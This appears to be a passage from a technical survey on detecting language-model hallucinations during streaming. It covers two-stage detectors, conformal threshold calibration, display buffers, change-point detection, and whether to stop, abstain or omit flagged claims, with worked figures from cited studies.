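A second, slower detector can recheck just the spans that the first one flags. In the running example, that means 6.4 spans per answer instead of 40. If it confirms 90% of the real hallucinations and 20% of the false alarms, 2.5 true and 0.7 false flags remain per answer. Flag precision rises from 44% to 78%, while recall falls from 70% to 63%. Raising the first detector's threshold until its recall was also 63% would leave about 2.5 false flags under the normal-curve assumption. The gain depends on the two detectors making different mistakes, for instance because the second checks the text against a source while the first uses hidden states.

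vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a system of this kind called HaluGate. (vLLM is open-source software for running language models.) It works as follows:

1. A classifier decides whether the user's prompt calls for factual checking at all. Poems and code skip the remaining steps.
2. If a tool or search has returned source text, a detector labels each token of the finished answer as supported or unsupported. The default threshold is 0.8, and the software merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans.
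3. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares each span with the source. If the source supports the span, the software discards the flag as a false alarm. If the source contradicts the span, it rates the error as severe, and if the source doesn't settle the matter, it rates the span as unverifiable.

vLLM reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59% for the token detector alone. About a third of its flags are false, and it misses nearly half of the hallucinations. These figures imply a recall of about 53%. The entailment step can only remove flags, so it can't recover hallucinations the detector missed. Even if it removed every false flag and kept every true one, F1 would rise only to about 69%. vLLM gives no precision or recall for the two stages together, so the actual improvement is unknown.

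The severity ratings are useful for the cost rule because the operator can choose a different response for each. HaluGate can add a warning to the message headers, insert one in the text, or block the answer. Blocking might be reasonable for contradictions and a warning for unverifiable spans. An implementer also has to give the entailment model enough text to judge, such as "built in 1950" rather than just "1950", which makes no claim that a source could contradict.

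The second check needs its own threshold, and the default may be far from the right one. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared models that judge whether a cited passage supports a claim. On 208 human-labelled pairs, AttrScore-3B caught 54% of the unsupported claims and rejected 10% of the supported ones. An entailment model based on DeBERTa caught 97% but rejected 75% of the supported ones. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.90, so most of the difference comes from their thresholds.

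At their default settings, such models often disagree about what to flag. In 300 cited sentences from working systems, 60 to 80% of the citations that one model flagged were judged supported by another. Requiring two models to agree would therefore discard most flags, and only human labels can show whether the discarded flags were false alarms.

A small model can do the second check. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that small entailment models scored claims against a source as well as large language models did. They report that the small models need more than 100 times less computation, but their estimates for 2,000 tokens show a 29-fold difference, with 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for DeBERTa and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b.

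### Requiring several high scores

A system can also wait for two or more tokens in an entity to cross the threshold before it acts. Suppose a correct entity has five tokens, each with an independent 2.1% chance of crossing the threshold. At least one crosses in 10% of such entities, but two or more cross in only 0.4%. The real reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and tend to score high together.

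Requiring two high scores suits the probe from Obeso and colleagues poorly, because their training concentrates the signal on a single token per span. The rule would miss many of the errors the probe detects best and would detect the others later.

### Recalibrating on the system's own traffic

Published detector results rarely show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another. At a 10% false positive rate, the LoRA probe had a recall of 71% on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that Obeso and colleagues kept out of training, and almost the same recall on LongFact. This measure sets the threshold separately on each dataset to reach the 10% rate, so the result shows that the probe's ranking carried over, but a single threshold might not have produced 10% on both. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained their detector on one question set and tested it on others, where the AUC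 mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector could also read the answer. They suggest using one detector for varied questions without retraining, but the operator would still have to check the threshold.

To set the threshold, the operator labels a sample of live answers and uses the scores of the correct entities. For a 10% false positive rate, the threshold is the score that 10% of the correct entities exceed. Estimating a very low rate takes a large sample. For a standard error of one fifth of the rate, the operator needs about 225 correct entities if the rate is 10% and nearly 10,000 if it is 0.26%, and more in both cases if errors are clustered.

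### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a labelled sample into a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to choose which claims to delete from a finished answer. Their scores measure confidence that a claim is true, the reverse of a hallucination score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n questions like those that users will ask, have the model answer them, and split the answers into claims.
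2. Score every claim, and have a person label it as correct or not.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the system keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. For an answer without false claims, it is the lowest possible score.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the n thresholds from low to high, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
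5. In every new answer, delete the claims that don't score above this threshold and merge the others into a text.

Suppose nine answers give the thresholds 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.88, and α is 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the system keeps only claims that score above 0.70.

The method guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that every claim left in a new answer is correct. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its own threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It falls in the first eight places in 80% of cases, and 0.70 is then strict enough to remove every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more claims. Nine answers are too few for a failure rate of 5%, because k would be 10 and there are only nine thresholds. That rate requires at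 least 19 answers.

The result holds on average over calibration samples and questions, so the rate for obscure people may be below 80%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation comes partly from the small test halves. In theory, with a target of 80%, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 8 points when calibrating on 25 answers and about 1.3 points when calibrating on 1,000.

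The system meets the guarantee by deleting claims, so answers lose content. The experiments used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and each claim's confidence score was how many of five further answers repeated it. On biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80%. Deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points on questions from Google users, and deleting a tenth raised it by about as much on mathematics problems. One answer listed four people called John Estes, and the system deleted all but the blues musician.

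The same argument about ranks can limit false alarms. One can record the highest hallucination score in each of 99 entirely correct answers and use the 90th smallest of these scores as the threshold. A new all-correct answer then has at least a 90% chance of passing without a flag. This holds even if false alarms cluster within answers, because the method compares whole answers. If the highest score is taken over all tokens, not only entity tokens, the guarantee also covers false alarms on tokens between entities.

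All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and the new one could be swapped without changing any probabilities. New kinds of question, model updates and intervention during generation can all break this assumption. For example, if the system deletes a claim and the model continues from the shortened text, the later sentences no longer come from the process that produced the calibration answers. The system can avoid this by hiding the claim from the reader but leaving it in the prefix, though it then loses any benefit of early correction.

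### Tests of the guarantee in 2026

*C-GRPO* (2026) states that the guarantee can weaken by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the live data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.2, a guarantee of 90% can fall to 70% but no lower. Operators seldom know this distance, and it can be large.

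Goo and colleagues measured a large drop in recall when the unsupported citations were harder to detect than those used for calibration. They used a version of the method that guarantees recall by calibrating only on the scores of unsupported citations. Their calibration examples paired claims with the wrong passages from the same scientific paper. On further examples of this kind, recall matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. On claims that people had judged unsupported, the 90% threshold caught only 37%. These claims' passages were on the right topic but didn't support them, and their average support score from the verifier was 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the mismatched passages. By the limit above, the two distributions must be at least 0.53 apart. Planted errors that are easy to detect will therefore make a detector's threshold look safer than it is. Recalibrating on the harder kind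 of citation restored the guarantee, but sent more citations to human review.

Thresholds sometimes transfer between datasets. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, set its thresholds for omitted content using one dataset and applied them to others. The failure rate stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. It had been well below the target on the original data, which left room for it to rise. However, the thresholds were inefficient on the new data, and the paper recommends recalibrating for each new domain.

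Chen and colleagues tested filtering whole answers with newer open models, giving each model a source text. When they calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers and tested on Qwen3-4B's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Some entailment scorers met the target but removed many more true claims, and their advantage did not hold consistently for other models.

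In a second test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. When a quarter of the claims in the test data were replaced, planting false claims in the calibration data restored the guarantee at a rate of a quarter but not at a rate of a tenth. The system then returned an empty text far more often, because the scores didn't separate the planted claims from the true ones and only a very strict threshold could exclude them. An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. An operator who recalibrates should therefore track the share of non-empty answers and the share of true claims that survive, as well as the share of answers without errors.

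## Deciding how much text to hold back before showing it

Most chat interfaces display each token as soon as the model writes it, so the user may see false words before the detector's score crosses the threshold. Delaying the display prevents this but makes the user wait longer for the first words.

### Immediate display, a fixed lag or whole sentences

The simplest delay is a fixed lag, in which the display runs B tokens behind the model. If the detector flags an error d tokens after it starts, the reader never sees the start of the error as long as d is at most B. In the Ellingsen biography, the error starts at "19" and the flag comes at "31", so a lag of one token hides the year. But the system often deletes text from before the error too. Rewinding to just after "botanist" also removes the five tokens ", born in Bergen in", so the lag must be at least six to hide everything that is deleted.

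A lag delays the first words but not the end of the answer. If the detector has kept up, the system releases everything left in the buffer as soon as the model finishes.

Releasing whole sentences suits detectors that need a complete claim. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a buffer for safety moderation, which looks for harmful text instead of false text. While the model writes one sentence, the guard checks the previous one, and the reader sees only sentences that have passed. Because the checks overlap with generation, they added 36 milliseconds to a simulated 160-token answer, compared with 576 if the model had paused for each check. When the guard flags a sentence, the model has already started the next one with the flagged sentence in its prefix, so the system has to discard both.

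The lag can also vary with the risk. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a low-compute score from inside a video generator to decide which chunks a slower model should check before release. The number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the guard acts averaged 46 out of 81 frames without any defence, 0.9 when the slow model checked every chunk, and 2.4 when it checked only high-scoring chunks. Checking only those chunks sent about a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video to the slow model as checking everything did. A text system could likewise run with a short lag and pause the display only when a probe's score rises, though the video results don't show how well this would work for false claims.

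### Retracting text that the reader can already see

Without a buffer, the system has to delete or replace false words already on the screen. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, describe the dilemma for moderators that read only finished text. Either the user sees harmful content before the system withdraws it, or every user waits for the complete answer.

The system may still retract an error before anyone has read it. Someone who reads five tokens a second reaches the hundredth token after 20 seconds, but a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces it after two. If the detector flags it 12 tokens later, the flag comes at 2.24 seconds, long before the reader gets there. This head start disappears if the reader skips ahead to look for a date, or if the recipient is another program that acts on the text as it arrives. Spoken output can't be retracted, but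 the model usually generates text faster than the voice speaks it, and the system can use the gap as a buffer.

Silently replacing an error is enough for readers who haven't reached it, but those who have may keep believing it unless the interface marks the change. The display software must also support deletion, since a plain text stream has no command for removing words already sent.

### The start of a hallucination as a change point

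The right lag depends on the detection delay, which AUC doesn't measure. Igor Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* treats the first hallucinated token in an answer as a change point, the moment when a series of measurements switches from one probability distribution to another. Statisticians have studied how to detect change points since the 1950s.

The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated spans. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contain at least one such span. The probability that the next token is hallucinated is 0.0044 after a correct token and 0.907 after a hallucinated one, so spans average 1 / (1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens.

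To compare detectors fairly, Itkin sets them all to the same average run length to a false alarm, which is the mean number of correct tokens between false alarms. He uses 100, or a 1% chance of a false alarm per token. This rate is high for the test answers, which average about 126 tokens, because an entirely correct answer of that length would get more than one false alarm on average.

The classical detection rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. At each token t it updates a running total:

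Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(Xₜ) / p₀(Xₜ)))

Xₜ is the set of measurements at that token, p₁ is their probability density in hallucinated text and p₀ is their density in correct text. The logarithm is positive when the measurements are more typical of hallucinated text. The rule raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Suppose h is 4.6 and the logarithms are −1.0 and −0.5 for two correct tokens, then 1.5, 2.0 and 1.4 for three hallucinated ones. The total stays at 0 for the first two tokens, then rises to 1.5, 3.5 and 4.9, which triggers the alarm two tokens after the first hallucinated one. One suspicious token among normal ones wouldn't trigger the alarm.

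Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule can be much faster than a certain limit. If γ is the average run length to a false alarm, the expected delay is at least about

ln γ / D

where D is the average evidence per hallucinated token, the mean of the logarithm above after the onset. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. The detectors in the study use 33 measurements per token, including token probabilities and scores for whether the source supports the text. For these, D is about 3.5, so the limit is ln 100 / 3.5 = 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A second way of estimating D gives 2.8 and a limit of 1.6 tokens.

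The detectors came nowhere near this limit:

| Detector | Mean delay among caught onsets, in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, scores each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees, score each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, direct threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information from token to token, but most of its advantage over the linear detector doesn't come from this memory. Decision trees without memory already cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to them cut it by another 4.5. The remaining difference of 1.9 tokens between the trees with CUSUM and the recurrent network is within the margin of error.

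The delays in the table exclude onsets that the detectors missed. If the delay for each missed onset is the number of tokens left in the answer, the mean delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Recall is low partly because the scoring counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, as it would be in a system that stops at its first alarm. This explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM catches 32% of onsets, up from 24%, when the threshold is stricter and false alarms come every 200 tokens. A system that handles a false alarm and keeps monitoring could still catch the later onset.

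Chance alone can produce similar recall. Suppose alarms occur at random with a probability of 1% per token, and the hallucination starts after 50 correct tokens in an answer of 125. The probability of no alarm before the onset is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, and the probability of at least one after it is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵ = 0.53. Random alarms would therefore appear to catch 32% of onsets with a mean delay of 32 tokens, almost exactly the linear detector's results. They would catch only about 7% within 12 tokens, so the recurrent network's shorter delay reflects real detection.

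### Why recalibration doesn't shorten the delay

Calibrated scores help an operator choose a threshold, but recalibrating them doesn't make the alarm come sooner. Halving every CUSUM increment also halves the threshold for the same false alarm rate, so the alarms fall on the same tokens.

Itkin expresses this through the evidence per token that a detector actually uses, which is roughly

I = 2m² / σ²

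where m is half the distance between the mean scores of hallucinated and correct tokens, and σ is the spread of the scores on correct tokens. Halving every score halves both m and σ and leaves I unchanged. For the recurrent network, m is 0.82 and σ is 1.25, which gives 0.86, close to the measured 0.78. At 0.78 per token, collecting 4.6 takes 5.9 tokens. The observed delay is twice that, partly because neighbouring tokens have very similar scores, so each new token adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

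A recalibration that also changed the shape of the score distribution raised I by only 12%. Adding a measure of whether five further samples contradicted each sentence provided new information but didn't reduce the delay either. Itkin suggests that measurements from inside the model might do better, but he didn't test any. His delays therefore may not apply to the probe of Obeso and colleagues, which uses hidden states and targets a different kind of error. The study is also by a single author, uses one corpus, and considers only the first onset in each answer.

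### What a 12-token buffer covers

At 50 tokens a second, holding back 12 tokens adds a delay of 12 / 50 = 0.24 seconds. Twelve tokens is slightly more than the recurrent network's mean delay of 11.5, but some alarms come later than the mean. The table assumes that the chance of an alarm is the same at every token after the hallucination starts, which works out to 8% per token for that mean delay. The last column multiplies the coverage by the detector's recall of 24%.

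| Lag in tokens | Added wait | Caught onsets that stay hidden | All onsets that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.10 s | 39% | 9% |
| 12 | 0.24 s | 66% | 16% |
| 24 | 0.48 s | 88% | 21% |
| 35 | 0.70 s | 95% | 23% |

Raising the lag from 12 to 35 tokens hides only another 7% of onsets. No lag could hide more than 24% with this detector and threshold, so beyond about half a second, a better detector would help more than a longer buffer.

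A long buffer is also less useful if most of the signal is in the first token of a false span. A detector that misses that token would then gain little by waiting for the rest. As mentioned earlier, *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel et al., 2025) found that the first token is much easier to detect than those after it. But its data also comes from RAGTruth, and the paper describes its detection setup as simplified and not a deployable classifier. It groups all kinds of hallucination together, so the pattern may not hold for dates.

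### Detectors trained on complete text

Many detectors are trained on finished answers and may raise far more false alarms on a half-written sentence than their published results suggest. The clearest measurements come from safety moderation. Li, Sheng and colleagues trained classifiers on complete responses and then applied them to each response as it grew. With Qwen2.5-7B as the classifier, the share of harmless responses that passed without an alarm fell from 93% to 63%, though the classifier still caught 98% of the harmful ones. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, fell from 92.8% to 78.6%. Smaller models lost between 3 and 10 points.

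A detector that checks a response at every token should raise more false alarms, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold. But this can't account for most of the drop, because a second detector of the same size also checked every token and passed 98% of harmless responses. The researchers trained it on labels for single tokens as well as whole responses, with a penalty when the two disagreed. On average, it identified harmful responses after reading 18% of their tokens.

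Yu and colleagues trained their guard on complete conversations, then added conversations that broke off after a sentence. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless exchanges, the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences rose from 61% to 89%. They argue that this isn't just a shift in the threshold, because the gains persisted in later sentences. But they don't give false positive rates for the guard trained without the partial conversations, so that guard may have flagged fewer responses overall, both harmful and harmless.

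Training on partial text can have different aims. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), the moderation model Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to find the first token at which a response becomes unsafe, while the paper's own guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict whether the response will eventually become harmful. A forecast is enough to decide whether to stop, but it doesn't identify which text to repair. If a detector flagged Ellingsen's profession because a false year was likely to follow, the system might delete a true claim.

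Early detection is probably easier for harmful text than for false text. A dangerous request often makes the whole response harmful. Li, Sheng and colleagues used such requests to induce harmful responses, in which 46% of sentences were harmful. In the RAGTruth test set, only 4% of tokens are hallucinated, and a false date may follow several true sentences without warning. The 18% result is therefore weak evidence of how soon a detector can find a false claim.

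The mismatch itself should carry over, because merely being unfinished can make a claim look unsupported. For example, "Ellingsen was born in Bergen in 19" ends in a number that no source contains. An operator can measure the effect by cutting labelled answers off at many points and running the detector on each partial answer. To set a threshold for live use, the operator should use each correct answer's highest score across its partial versions.

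### Reasoning traces as drafts

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. If the interface doesn't display the trace, it can serve as a buffer that adds no waiting time, because the model would have written it anyway. The system can check the trace for errors and act before the answer begins.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish between checking whether a step introduces something false or unsupported and checking whether the reasoning so far rests on false premises. The results can differ because a trace may contain an error that the model later corrects, or a sound step that builds on an earlier mistake. The researchers had Claude 4.5 label over 200,000 steps from three models in both ways, then trained a probe for each check on the models' hidden states. The probe that judges the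 reasoning so far also receives the step probe's score.

The method reportedly classified 78% of traces correctly as the reasoning unfolded. But 73% of Llama-3.1-8B's final answers were hallucinated, so flagging every trace from that model would have been correct 73% of the time.

The single-step detector missed most errors near the start of the trace. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its recall on Llama-3.1-8B was 31 to 34% in the first third and over 80% in the last third. However, its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.82, so its scores separated true from false steps better at the start. Errors are rarer there, and the fixed threshold was too high to catch most of them. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more errors but would also raise more false alarms.

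*Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) offers the opposite setting for harmful content. Its monitor can use a higher threshold during the first tokens, because the opening of a reasoning trace tends to cause false alarms. Operators should therefore set early thresholds separately for each detector rather than copying them from safety moderation.

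A false alarm in a hidden trace does less harm than one in the answer, because the reader loses nothing directly. The system can also wait for the trace to end, which gives the model time to correct itself.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train the model to judge its own draft. It labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases the answer on the reliable steps. For Ellingsen, the trace might mark her profession and birthplace as reliable and the year 1931 as unreliable, and the answer would give only the first two. They prepared the training data as follows:

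1. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. An automatic checker splits each step into claims and searches the web for evidence. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 revises the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
4. The model learns to produce the labelled trace and the revised answer.

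In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision raised average factual precision from 68% to 80%. The main tests used VeriScore, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to a fixed target. Averaged over five sets of questions, the score rose from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen3-14B to abstain from whole answers lowered its score to 44.2, because too many answers contained nothing useful.

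The labels account for only part of the improvement. On biographies, Qwen3-14B scored 43.5 before training, 48.1 after training without the labels and 54.7 with the full method. Answers from the three Qwen3 models also became 56 to 63% shorter, which cut generation time by 21 to 37%. VeriScore doesn't count supported claims beyond its target number, so the scores may not reflect everything the shorter answers leave out.

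An outside detector might be able to supply the labels instead, though Luo and colleagues didn't test this. When they changed labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers became longer, and the reverse change made them shorter, so the model responds to labels it didn't choose. The unreliable steps stay in the prefix while the model writes its answer, unless the system deletes them first. Since the answer can contain claims that never appeared in the trace, a system that relies on the draft still needs to check the answer before showing it.

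## Stopping, abstaining or leaving out the flagged claim

The system can stop generating, abstain from answering or leave out the flagged claim without resampling or looking anything up. It can also keep the claim and add a warning. All four responses are simple, but all except the warning remove text, some of which will be true.

### Four procedures

To abstain, the system stops generating, discards the draft and shows a prewritten message. The message should name the missing information, such as "I don't have reliable information about Marta Ellingsen's year of birth", so that the user knows what to look up. A template is safer than an apology generated by the model, which could contain new claims. The system also has to remove the draft from the conversation history, or the rejected year will be part of the model's context for the next question. Since the user shouldn't see any of the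 draft, the buffer must hold the entire answer, which is practical for one sentence but slow for a long biography.

Ending the text early takes more care because most flags come in mid-sentence:

1. During generation, record where each sentence without a flag ends.
2. When a flag comes, stop and delete everything after the last recorded position.
3. Remove anything the cut has left hanging, such as a heading with no text under it, an open quotation mark, or "She made three discoveries:" followed by only one.
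4. Add a fixed note, for example "This answer is incomplete. It stops here because the next statement may be wrong."
5. If no sentence remains, or the remaining ones don't answer the question, abstain.

In the Ellingsen biography, the detector fires during the opening sentence, so a system that can end its output only after a complete sentence has no text to return and must abstain.

Omission keeps more text but requires more editing:

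1. Let the model finish the sentence, so that the extent of the claim is clear.
2. Delete the smallest phrase that contains the claim and leaves a grammatical sentence. "In 1931" can go by itself. If the flagged words are the subject, the whole sentence has to go.
3. Check the remaining text for words that relied on the deleted ones, such as "she", "therefore" or "both".
4. Delete the same words from the prefix and continue from the shortened text.
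5. Keep a list of omitted claims, because the model may make the same claim again two sentences later.
6. Mark the gap or add a note such as "This biography leaves out her year of birth because we could not confirm it."

Without the note, a reader can't tell whether the system removed something or the model never mentioned it.

A warning leaves the text as it is, and the display software underlines the flagged words or puts a remark beside them. The operator should keep the remark out of the prefix unless they have tested how it affects the rest of the answer. Warnings help readers who are willing to check a claim, but a program that copies a flagged year into a database will probably ignore them.

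### Abstaining on short questions

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers that a grader marks as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They used probes trained with the penalty for changing the model's behavior. As soon as any token's score exceeds a threshold t, the system stops generating and outputs an abstention such as "I don't know". With t set to 1, which turns the monitoring off, Llama-3.3-70B attempted roughly 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly.

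The table compares no intervention with a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns follow from the other figures.

| Model | Attempt rate | Accuracy on attempted questions | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
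| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. That estimate fits the two Llama models and Mistral, which lost 46 to 55%, but Gemma lost 61% and Qwen 71%. The number of wrong answers fell by 80 to 87%.

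For Llama-3.3-70B, four out of five abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The system withheld 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. If the model were wrong on 10% of the questions it attempts, 14% of the abstentions would replace a wrong answer, because flags are less precise when wrong answers are rarer.

A detector that reads only the question can decide before the model writes anything, so it needs no buffer. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 0.87 from the question alone and 0.94 from the question and answer together.

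Models can also abstain without a detector, but not reliably. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared two scores that a model computes just before its first word, one for the most likely opening of an answer and the other for the most likely opening of an abstention. The higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Across ten models, answering scored higher on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions. The gap between the scores was usually smaller on these questions, so the models had some indication that they couldn't answer them.

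A small classifier trained on the few model components that drive the choice to answer or abstain raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The unanswerable questions were deliberately made that way, for example by leaving out a supporting document. Cases where the model never learned the fact may be harder to recognise.

SimpleQA answers contain a single fact, so abstaining loses only that fact. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a system cuts a long answer short.

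### Five entities or thirty-four

The running example, an answer with 40 entities of which four are false, shows how much text each response removes. At 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, an entity passes without a flag with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84. If the system omits only the flagged entities, it delivers 40 × 0.84 = 33.6 of them on average. If it stops at the first flag, it delivers

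0.84 + 0.84² + 0.84³ + … + 0.84⁴⁰ ≈ 5.2

Half of the answers would contain fewer than four entities.

The share of false entities is the same for both responses. An entity is false and unflagged with probability 0.03, so 0.03 / 0.84 = 3.6% of delivered entities are false. Stopping also discards everything after the flag, but if errors are independent, the discarded text has the same mix of true and false entities as the text before the flag.

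The next table repeats the calculation for the stricter thresholds discussed earlier.

| False positive rate | Recall | Delivered when stopping | Delivered when omitting | False among delivered, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 5.2 | 33.6 | 3.6% |
| 3% | 47% | 11.9 | 37.0 | 5.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 19.6 | 38.4 | 7.3% |
| 0.26% | 16% | 28.0 | 39.3 | 8.6% |

Under these assumptions, stopping is never the best choice. At the 10% setting, readers get 27 true entities for every false one, whether the system stops or omits the flagged claim. If a false entity does less harm than 27 true ones do good, omission is best, because each delivered entity is worth having on average and omission delivers the most. If it does more harm, even unflagged text does more harm than good, and the system should abstain.

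These figures assume that the system can delete a single entity. If it deletes whole sentences of four entities each, a sentence passes with probability 0.84⁴, or about 50%. Omitting the flagged sentences then delivers about 20 entities, and stopping at the first one delivers about four. It is therefore worth finding the smallest phrase to delete.

Marking flagged entities with a warning, rather than omitting them, keeps all 40 entities in the text. The 33.6 unmarked entities are the same ones that omission would leave. Of the 6.4 marked entities, 44% are false, so the warning should say "may be wrong" rather than "incorrect", which would be untrue of more than half of them.

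### When errors depend on one another

Real errors aren't independent, and most kinds of dependence favour stopping. Suppose again that a quarter of the answers contain 16 false entities each and the rest contain none. Omission still delivers 33.6 entities per answer, 3.6% of them false. Stopping now delivers 8.9 entities from an answer without errors and 1.9 from one with 16 false entities, because the first flag comes sooner. Across all answers, 1.2% of the entities delivered by stopping are false.

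A system can get much of this benefit without stopping at the first flag if it omits and counts flagged claims, then abandons the answer at the eighth flag. With the rates above, about 4% of error-free answers would reach eight flags, compared with nearly all answers with 16 false entities. To withdraw an answer completely, the system must hold back the whole answer. With a shorter buffer, it can only stop at the eighth flag, after delivering about 15 entities from a bad answer.

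Stopping has a larger advantage when each claim is derived from the one before. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and an error in step 4 makes every later step false. With the same detector, omission leaves an average of 2.7 true steps and 2.1 false ones, so 44% of the remaining steps are false. Stopping at the first flag leaves an average of 2.4 true steps and 0.3 false ones, so 11% are false. Even with a perfect detector, omission would only match stopping, since both would leave just the first three steps.

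Snowballing at the rate estimated earlier is a weaker reason to stop. If the system deletes flagged claims from the prefix, only missed errors can affect later text. If each error left in place causes 0.27 further errors, the 1.2 missed errors in the example would raise the false share from 3.6% to about 3.9%. If the system hides flagged claims from the reader but leaves them in the prefix, all four errors can cause others, and the share rises to about 4.6%.

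Leaving out a claim can also damage the text that remains. Deleting "She studied under Professor Dahl" leaves the "he" in "He encouraged her to collect mosses" with no one to refer to. A reader may then take "he" to mean the wrong person, which turns a true statement into a false one. Stopping avoids this because it keeps only text written before the deleted part.

### Tests on long answers

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of truncation in *Know When To Stop*, though with models that are now old. They had Llama-2-70B write biographies of 500 people and checked every fact with an automatic pipeline. They compared simple rules for stopping early. One ended the text when the end-of-text token was among the five or ten most probable next tokens. Another sampled three more biographies, scored how poorly each sentence agreed with them, and stopped before the score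 rose a set percentage above its value for the first sentence.

| Stopping rule | Facts per biography | Factual precision | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| End-of-text token in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| End-of-text token in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Disagreement up by 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% |
| Disagreement up by 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.7% |
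| Best cut, chosen with the labels | 10 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

The last row is an upper bound because its cuts are chosen using labels for true and false facts, which a running system doesn't have. Each biography is cut at the point that best separates true facts before it from false facts after it. Even these cuts removed 58% of the correct facts along with 92% of the false ones. In 37% of the biographies, the cut fell within the first tenth of the facts, leaving very little text.

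The end-of-text rule does not check whether claims are true, yet precision rose by 13 points when it used the top five tokens. This suggests that the early facts were more reliable, unlike in the 40-entity example, where the error rate was constant. The gain should be smaller with better models. In the GPT-4o biographies of Zhao and colleagues, precision was only four percentage points higher at 100 words than at 500, so cutting four fifths of the text might raise precision by about that much.

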